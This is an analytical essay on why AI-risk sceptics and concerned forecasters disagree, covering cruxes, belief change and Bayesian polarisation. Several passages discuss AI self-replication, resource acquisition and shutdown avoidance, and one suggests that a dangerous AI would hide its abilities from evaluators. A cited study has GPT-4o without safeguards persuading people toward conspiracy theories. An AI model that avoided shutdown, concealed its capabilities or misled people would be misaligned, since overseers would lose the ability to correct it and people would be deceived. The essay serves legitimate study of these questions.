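Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose a logarithmic measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. By their formula, however, K is almost nine times as large for the second change. Dividing K by the value of the crystal ball reverses the order, giving about 4.9% of the maximum for the first change and 0.8% for the second. The percentages therefore suit the researchers' purpose better than the raw values of K.

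### What an answer does to a disagreement

A question can be valuable to two people without bringing them closer together. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much less two people can expect to disagree once they know the answer. The disagreement D between two forecasts, a and b, is K(a, b) + K(b, a), and

VOD = D now − (w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if C does not happen)

Here w is the geometric mean of the two people's odds for C, which the organisers converted back to a probability. A crux is "convergent" if its VOD is positive, which means it should narrow the disagreement, and "divergent" if its VOD is negative, which means it should widen it.

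The best convergent crux was whether the evaluation organisation METR (then called ARC Evals), or a similar project, would find by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things: plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down "in the wild". It ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The pair with the median result was Blake, a sceptic who gave the finding a 15% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant who gave it 31.5%. The compromise between their forecasts is about 22%.

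| | Blake's risk forecast | Yael's risk forecast | Gap (points) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find all three abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

VOD = 0.493 − (0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401) ≈ 0.026

This is about 5.35% of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues multiply the 22.7-point gap by that percentage and get 1.2 points. Averaging the two future gaps directly, with the same weights, gives about 1.0 point.

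Blake's forecast would hardly change whatever evaluators found. If they found dangerous abilities, the gap between Blake's and Yael's forecasts would widen to 30 points. It would narrow only if they found none and Yael became less worried.

The expected narrowing also depends on whose probabilities are right. Yael gives the finding a 31.5% chance, and the gap would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it. Yael should therefore expect an average gap of 22.7 points, the same as the present one. Blake, who thinks the finding less likely, should expect the gap to shrink by 1.8 points. Neither can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, so the narrowing comes entirely from their disagreement about how likely the finding is, like the disagreement between F and G about warnings.

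Other pairs could expect the question to remove more of their disagreement. Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, while Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. The question should remove about 23% of their disagreement, because Riley's risk estimate would drop from 30% to 24% if evaluators found nothing.

### Each side's best questions

The table shows each group's median forecasts for seven of the events. The values are also medians, expressed as percentages of the value of perfect foresight.

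| Event by 2030 (shortened) | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Value: concerned | Value: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |
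| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology that could wipe out humanity by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, while the sceptics' were about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that resolving one group's uncertainties would often do little to persuade the other. The evaluators' finding is an exception, since it ranks second for the sceptics in this table. By raw value it ranks only eighth for them, so it is missing from the paper's list of the sceptics' top cruxes.

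The sceptics gave this finding a low value mainly because they thought it so unlikely. If evaluators did find it, the sceptics' median forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The median value becomes about 120 times as high if the sceptics' probability for the finding is replaced with the concerned group's, which was around 25%.

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. They included whether the US government would require tests of AI before release, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, so instrumental convergence could still be a crux even though this version of the question was not.

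With 11 people in each group, much of the ranking could be chance. The authors drew thousands of possible groups from the same participants to see which rankings survived. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely noise. (Their best question beat each of the others in about three-quarters of the samples.)

### Waiting for one's peers

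For both groups, the most valuable question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of five researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would not change their forecasts.

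This made it the most divergent crux for the median pair. Riley, at 30%, would drop to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would stay there either way. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, Riley and Claire would probably end up further apart.

People may follow their peers because they treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely than a desire to fit in. If someone whose reasoning people trust becomes much less worried, something has probably happened that would persuade them too. They don't infer this when the change of mind comes from someone whose reasoning they already consider flawed.

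This kind of crux is a disappointing explanation of the dispute because it doesn't identify the evidence that would change anyone's mind. If everyone waits for their peers to change their minds, nobody will. The sceptics' version is also partly about the sceptics themselves, since nine of them were among the tournament's superforecasters. That question accounted for four of the 13 discarded sets of forecasts, more than any other.

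### Why events by 2030 explain so little

Even the best question would remove only a small part of the typical disagreement. One reason is that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because that alone would put today's forecast above 0.1%. Another is that 70 years remain between 2030 and 2100.

The organisers asked about only one event at a time. Several small surprises might together change a forecast a great deal, or they might provide the same information and change it little more than one of them would alone. For example, an AI that can avoid shutdown is probably more likely if AI also writes and releases better AI. Without forecasts for combinations of events, nobody can calculate how much of the gap the cruxes explain together.

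The forecasts were also unstable. One question was about the risk of existential catastrophe after two AI disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17%, below their starting point, when they spent an hour. Individual answers in the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because a disaster shows that AI is dangerous but also gives people a reason to act.

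People may also be poor at predicting what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their forecasts little, but within the same two months, three of them lowered their forecasts because of growing attention to AI risk, one from 60% to 30%. The estimate that a crux would close one point of the gap is also a prediction of how people will change their minds, and nobody has good evidence that such predictions are accurate.

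### Agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation is about what happens after 2030. At a participant's suggestion, the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes: human extinction caused by AI, the loss of more than half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10 (the median country scored about 5.7 in 2020–2022).

| When the bad outcome happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
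|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The organisers calculated the last row from the median forecasts that none of these outcomes would happen. The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40% because medians, unlike one person's probabilities, don't have to be consistent with one another.

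80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. This is true, and surprising given that the sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Several sceptics said their own forecasts were worryingly high. One saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance that most of humanity would die than to a 25% chance.

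But the two groups agree on the total only in the way that Researchers A and B agreed on 20%. The concerned group expects the danger to be largely over by 2100, whether or not a catastrophe has happened, while the sceptics expect most of it after that date. The sceptics' figures put the highest risk between 2100 and 2200, since the 20% they assign to the eight centuries after 2200 averages less than 3% per century. The two groups would therefore give different advice to someone choosing between urgent safety work now and slow preparation.

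The wider definition also includes outcomes that the sceptics thought more likely than the concerned group did. The sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life much worse by 2100, for example through a global surveillance state, while the concerned group gave 2%. The two groups were furthest apart on whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, which the sceptics put at 0.02% and the concerned group at 12%.

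When asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics said 1% and the concerned group said 32%. The sceptics' belief that some people would survive almost any catastrophe therefore explains only part of the gap.

### From powerful AI to AI in charge

The groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed much more about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450, and three sceptics answered "never". Some participants did not think this displacement would necessarily be bad.

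In follow-up interviews and written comments, the sceptics explained why it might take centuries:

- Some important tasks will still need people, as self-driving cars have shown.
- Controlling resources requires physical abilities, which will take longer to develop than mental ones.
- AI may run out of useful training data.
- People may decide not to use powerful AI widely, or may find it too expensive.

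The sceptics gave the last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%. Several of these reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's effects lag far behind its abilities. Concerned participants replied that AI would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world through computers, or by paying or threatening people.

The groups also disagreed about what goals powerful AI would have. Concerned participants thought that many different goals would lead an AI to remove humans, as a threat or as a side effect of using the Earth's resources. Sceptics accepted that such goals are possible but saw no good reason to expect them, given the huge range of goals an AI could have. One sceptic compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but don't try to exterminate everywhere.

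Even explosive economic growth would not settle these disputes. The only question with a later deadline was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference.

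Vincent and Stella were both concerned about AI risk. If the growth happened, Vincent would put the risk at 60%, because AI that useful would also be powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella would lower it to 1%. The question excluded production by AI outside human control, so Stella would take a "yes" to show that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

### Does the dispute come from different worldviews?

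The fourth explanation is that the two sides reason differently about the future in general. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of events rarely happen as predicted. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, and its members often started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

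A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this does not yet show a difference in worldview. If the concerned participants trust long arguments on most subjects, they have a general way of reasoning, which could be good or bad. If they trust them only on AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test which is true and list the question for further research.

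Another commenter suggested that the burden of proof explains the difference. AI has never wiped out humanity, so a sceptic can point to the past, while anyone who expects the future to be different needs a theory to explain why. On this view, the same people might swap styles in a debate where past events supported the concerned side.

The first commenter accepted that this was probably the explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group's case, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever has to make them. The commenter also saw the failure to persuade people with good forecasting records as strong evidence that the argument is weak, and thought AI safety researchers had more to lose by admitting a mistake.

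That inference is weaker because the organisers did not pick the superforecasters at random. They chose people who had stayed below 1% through months of discussion in the tournament and were therefore unlikely to change their forecasts now. Many of the concerned participants were probably self-selected, as in the tournament. Comparing two such groups exaggerates differences in reasoning. It also makes them hard to separate from differences in profession and personality. For example, the organisers noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines.

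Open Philanthropy could also have influenced the results. It funded the study, helped choose the concerned participants and recommended reading, and its researchers were to judge several of the questions. Its network may have favoured one version of the case for concern over others. But if the funder had pushed the sceptics towards greater concern, they would probably have moved more than they did.

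The wording of the questions is a more serious problem because it can make a factual misunderstanding look like a deep disagreement. Suppose a question is whether AI will resist shutdown. A concerned participant might picture a system that defies governments, while a sceptic pictures a laboratory test that only technically meets the question's criteria. They would give different conditional forecasts even if they would react identically to the same event.

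Something like this probably happened with the question about METR. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found its terms confusing, and thought one criterion would be much harder to meet than the others for models that need specialised hardware. James, a sceptic, pointed out that a model might only barely have the three abilities. Ume, a concerned participant, would have lowered a 60% forecast to 3% after a positive finding, reasoning that a dangerous AI would hide such abilities and only an aligned one would demonstrate them.

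Rosenberg and colleagues recognise most of these problems. They also admit that the two groups contain many different views, and that they don't know why people prefer one style of reasoning. The participants disagreed about evidence, and often said so, but the study cannot show whether this disagreement caused their different forecasts or whether both had a common cause.

### An early answer

Most of the questions will not resolve until 2030, but AI already appears to have met the terms of at least one. The question was whether AI would find the key pieces of a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics (the Collatz conjecture, or an unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problem). The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by two to one.

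The answer to the question should have almost no effect on the dispute. The question's value was zero for the median sceptic and 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. If participants react as they predicted, the median will be 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, both unchanged from the end of the project.

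## How often argument with opponents changes minds

The forecasters in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk hardly changed their views in eight weeks. Comparing them with other people who have argued with opponents, or listened to a strong case for AI risk, can help show whether this is unusual.

### Scientists who worked with their opponents

For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Calvin Isch, Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark searched for adversarial collaborations that had produced new data, on subjects from loss aversion to parapsychology. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects, and 29 people from 13 projects took part. Twenty-four answered a ten-question survey and five gave interviews. Three of the 29 had been neutral arbiters.

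The researchers sorted the answers about belief change into three groups. Of the 29 participants, 10 (34%) reported updating, 7 (24%) reported no updating, and 12 (41%) said it was complicated. With so few answers, the true share who would report updating could plausibly be from 20% to 53%.

The 34% is the share of scientists who reported updating when asked whether "either of you" had shifted. It could include scientists who thought that only their opponent had moved, so it is not the share who changed their own minds.

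Some people who gave complicated answers objected to the question. One thought that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science. Others had learned when their own prediction holds and when their opponent's does, or thought that each theory had "evolved a bit". This second group may have changed their minds about a great deal without giving up their theory.

No scientist thought the results favoured their opponent's side more than their own, and five complained that their opponent had not changed their mind enough. This looks like bias, though people whose theories did badly may have been less willing to answer, and the results were often mixed. One arbiter of several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but thought the results had not warranted it.

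All these answers rely on memory, because nobody had recorded the scientists' beliefs beforehand. Everyone who answered came from a project that was finished or nearly finished. The researchers also contacted people from a project that had broken down, but none replied. Clark and Tetlock have long promoted adversarial collaboration and had worked on one of the projects. Still, 27 of the 29 participants would do it again, nine only under the right conditions, so many evidently found it useful without winning or losing the argument.

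These scientists had also run new experiments together, whereas the participants in the AI risk project mostly exchanged arguments. Scientists do seem to change their minds in response to data. In *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies*, research teams rated the claim that religious people report higher well-being, then analysed data on it. Afterwards, 45% of the teams found the claim more plausible, 10% found it less plausible and 45% had not changed their rating. But most had expected the claim to be true, and they had no opposing theory to defend. A study of 1,096 psychologists, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), found that they changed their beliefs after seeing the results of large repeat experiments, though by less than the evidence warranted.

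### Five hundred readers

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls of the American public, with about 570 participants in total and 500 in the largest. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI is to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated again.

In the first poll, each argument came with a list of counterarguments. Among people who saw such lists, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 made no change. Many who lowered their estimates had nevertheless called the argument fairly compelling. The organisers removed the counterarguments for the largest poll, where 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% made no change. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

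The counterarguments may well explain the difference, but the organisers compared separate polls and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. The result of the large poll is also weak. Of the 500 people, 20% (100) changed their answers in one direction and 15% (75) in the other. If people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down, a gap this large would appear about one time in 15.

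One of the eleven texts was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Readers found it the third most compelling, perhaps because they agreed with it about music, although it was among the worst at raising estimates of risk. The argument from expert opinion was the worst. It mentioned that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while the median starting estimate among readers was 11%. A commenter suggested that readers who had started above 5% moved towards it.

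The answer format also affected estimates. Some people typed a number, others moved a slider, and the rest pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Estimates changed more often with the slider, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. A researcher who used a slider without a control group could easily mistake this imprecision for changes of opinion. People who used buttons gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

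### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

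About 180 people attended, and 89 gave before-and-after answers that could be matched. They estimated the probability that AI will cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies can develop it largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50% to 70% and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. The mean is the better guide because people chose from seven wide ranges, so the median can jump 20 points when only a few people move to another range.

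| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if they were hearing the arguments for the first time. Their starting estimates were not noticeably lower than the others', so having more room to move up does not explain the difference. None of the ten experts raised their estimates, but this result is much less certain. There would be about an 8% chance of it even if experts raised their estimates as often as people who know a great deal (22%). People also rated their own familiarity, and did so after the event.

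The poll had no control group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely under their best-fitting hypothesis as if rises and falls were equally common. That rules out chance fairly well, but respondents may still have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. The poll was anonymous, which reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and the main speaker co-wrote the paper.

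Field's randomised reading test on AI experts detected no significant shift. This is compatible with the Harvard result, because an hour with a speaker is a stronger intervention than five minutes of reading and most of the Harvard audience were not experts. The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to disputes among AI safety researchers, and they show the least movement towards the speaker.

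### The same evidence, opposite directions

Researchers who already know an argument have little reason to change their minds when they hear it again. New evidence should give them more reason to, but two people can reason correctly about the same evidence and still move further apart.

Suppose L and M both think there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will seek power, which is odds of 0.25. A research group then publishes a report claiming that it will. L trusts the group and thinks it would publish such a report with a probability of 80% if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. M thinks the group would have published something more convincing if the claim were true, and resorts to reports like this when it has nothing better. M's probabilities are 40% and 60%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

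L: 0.25 × 0.8/0.2 = 1, or a probability of 50%

M: 0.25 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.17, or a probability of 14%

They both started at 20% and read the same report, and they ended 36 points apart only because they disagreed about the group. M's distrust has to be quite strong for this to happen. If M thought the group would publish the report whether or not the claim was true, the ratio would be 1 and M would stay at 20%.

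In the experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, participants believed a claim more after hearing it from a reliable source and less after hearing it from an unreliable one. *Bayes Factor vs. Posterior Predictive Model Assessment* describes a study by Cook and Lewandowsky in which the same scientific information strengthened liberals' belief in climate change and weakened conservatives'. One explanation is that the conservatives thought the information was fraudulent and took the supposed fraud as a sign that no real evidence existed.

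When sources conflict, milder differences in trust are enough to move people in opposite directions. Suppose the research group says that AI will seek power and an AI company says that it won't. L thinks the group is right about such questions 80% of the time and the company 55% of the time, while M thinks the company is right 80% of the time and the group 55%. If both start out giving a 20% chance that AI will seek power, L rises to 45% and M falls to 7%, although both think each source is right more than half the time.

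Trust can then reinforce the split. The experiments on source reliability also found that people rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected. In *Knowledge through social networks*, judging sources this way polarised simulated people who had begun with identical views. The habit can improve accuracy, but its side effects appear when evidence from outside the network is less reliable, which is a particular problem for forecasts about 2100.

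*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) uses an example about economic and immigration policy to show that even people who interpret evidence identically can polarise if they are considering more than one question. In an AI version with the same numbers, P and Q are both unsure whether alignment is hard and whether society will respond too slowly. They then learn that both answers depend on how suddenly AI improves, so either both problems will occur or neither will, but they do not learn which.

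| | P before | P after | Q before | Q after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |
| Only hard alignment | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Only a slow response | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Neither | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |

P's probability that alignment is hard falls from 37.5% to 25%, while Q's rises from 62.5% to 75%. Their views on a slow response diverge in the same way. But if catastrophe requires both problems, P's estimate of the risk doubles from 12.5% to 25% and Q's from 37.5% to 75%. A survey of the separate premises would show them moving in opposite directions, while a survey of the overall risk would show both becoming more worried.

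Danenberg also proves a limit on this kind of polarisation. Evidence that people agree on how to interpret can push them apart on every separate question, but not on every combination of answers.

If a disagreement comes from background assumptions, more evidence may not help until people have discussed those assumptions. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) looked for signs of this in 3,051 debates on a Reddit forum where people publicly mark the replies that change their minds. Conceding a point and showing empathy predicted that someone would change their mind. Direct challenges and deflection predicted the opposite, as did appeals to logic and evidence, though more weakly. However, a language model labelled the replies, with limited checking by people, and the analysis did not control for the replies' length or topic. People may also concede more when they already agree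 about most things.

### Wishes and loyalties

A Bayesian model can make almost any disagreement look reasonable, because an analyst can always suppose that people trust different sources. The model does not explain why they trust those sources. M may distrust the research group for good reasons, or simply because M dislikes its conclusions. Psychologists call the second motivated reasoning.

*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) notes that rational and motivated learning "often look similar" and proposes to separate them by changing the order in which people receive information. A Bayesian should end up with the same belief whatever the order. If people reach different conclusions when they learn their party's position early rather than late, knowing that position has probably changed how they treat the information that follows.

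*The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2024) used a different test for politically motivated reasoning. Each person first gave an estimate that they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source that might or might not be truthful then told them it was too high or too low. Since they had considered both equally likely, the message should not have affected how truthful they thought the source was. But Thaler found evidence of politically motivated reasoning on seven topics, including crime, climate change and gun laws. An earlier version (2020) also found signs that supporters of both parties were motivated to believe their own side knew more about the issues.

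Nobody seems to have published a test like this on AI safety researchers. The test would be easy to adapt, using questions with known answers, such as how many of last year's safety tests a given model failed. If worried researchers were more likely to trust a message that the number was higher than they had guessed, and sceptics were more likely to trust a message that it was lower, both groups would be showing motivated reasoning.

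Trust in institutions does not fully explain polarisation either, since *Understanding factual belief polarization* found that people who trusted the media and science were about as polarised over facts as people who did not, except possibly on climate. In *Bayesian or biased?*, people who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking held political beliefs closer to those of an unbiased Bayesian, so intelligence does not seem to make people more biased. These studies concern the general public and party politics, so they are only a rough guide to a small professional field where many people know one another.

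Reasonable responses, such as the forecasters' readiness to follow their own peers, are also easy to mistake for loyalty. Woodard (2025) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing* that another person's change of mind can be a good reason to re-examine a question. In the model that Young and de‐Wit (2025) present in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, a source is more persuasive when its claim goes against its known bias. A famous pessimist who becomes less worried about AI should therefore persuade people more than an optimist who repeats an old opinion.

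Dorst explains in *Rational Polarization* that, under standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational to polarise in a predictable direction. If a sceptic knows that a debate will leave them more sceptical, they should be more sceptical already. Dorst thinks predictable polarisation can be rational, but has to reject the standard assumptions to defend this view. Organisers of a debate could check for predictable polarisation by asking participants beforehand which way they expect to move. If most correctly predicted that they would move further from their opponents, the usual Bayesian defence of polarisation would not apply.

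### A trial of the methods

A randomised trial of double crux could test argument mapping at the same time, and show how much people's estimates change without any conversation. The organisers would pair each concerned researcher with a sceptic, give everyone the same reading, and randomly assign the pairs to one of four groups:

- double crux with a trained facilitator;
- drawing an argument map together;
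- free discussion, with the same time and ground rules;
- no conversation.

Everyone would privately estimate the probability of catastrophe, the probability of each main step towards it, and how much their proposed cruxes would change their minds. They would answer in the same format before the conversations, straight afterwards and six months later. The pairs who never talked would answer on the same dates, because a new model or law could change everyone's estimates during the trial.

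Suppose the average gap between partners starts at 30 points in every group. After six months it is 22 points in the double crux group, 24 in the free discussion group and 27 in the group that had no conversation. Someone who studied only the double crux group would credit the method with closing 8 points. But 3 of those points would have closed without any conversation and free discussion would have closed another 3, so double crux itself closed 2.

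Detecting such small effects takes a lot of people. As a guide to what a brief exercise can achieve, participants in *Overcoming resistance to belief revision and correction of misinformation beliefs* received evidence that challenged their opposition to nuclear power. Some had first imagined how events might have turned out differently, and they changed their views more than the others did (by 1.18 points against 0.66 in one experiment and 1.64 against 1.11 in another). The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations each time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between two groups, the trial would need

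2 × (2.8/0.4)² = 98 people per group

or 392 in all. Taking people's first estimates into account would reduce this considerably. If first and final estimates correlate at 0.8, the trial would need only 1 − 0.8² = 36% as many, or about 35 per group. It would need somewhat more in practice, because partners influence each other. This is more than twice the number of leaders who answered the 2026 Summit survey, so the organisers would have to recruit from the wider field.

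Researchers testing double crux would also need to collect final estimates from people who quit, and count those estimates in the group each person was assigned to. If people who found double crux irritating quit and their answers were left out, the method would look better than it is.

Finally, the trial should measure accuracy as well as change. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. A version without its usual safeguards was as good at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it. Conversation can evidently make people's beliefs less accurate, so participants in the trial should also forecast events that will resolve within the six months. If some of the cruxes resolve in that time too, the organisers can check whether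 people change their minds as much as they said they would.
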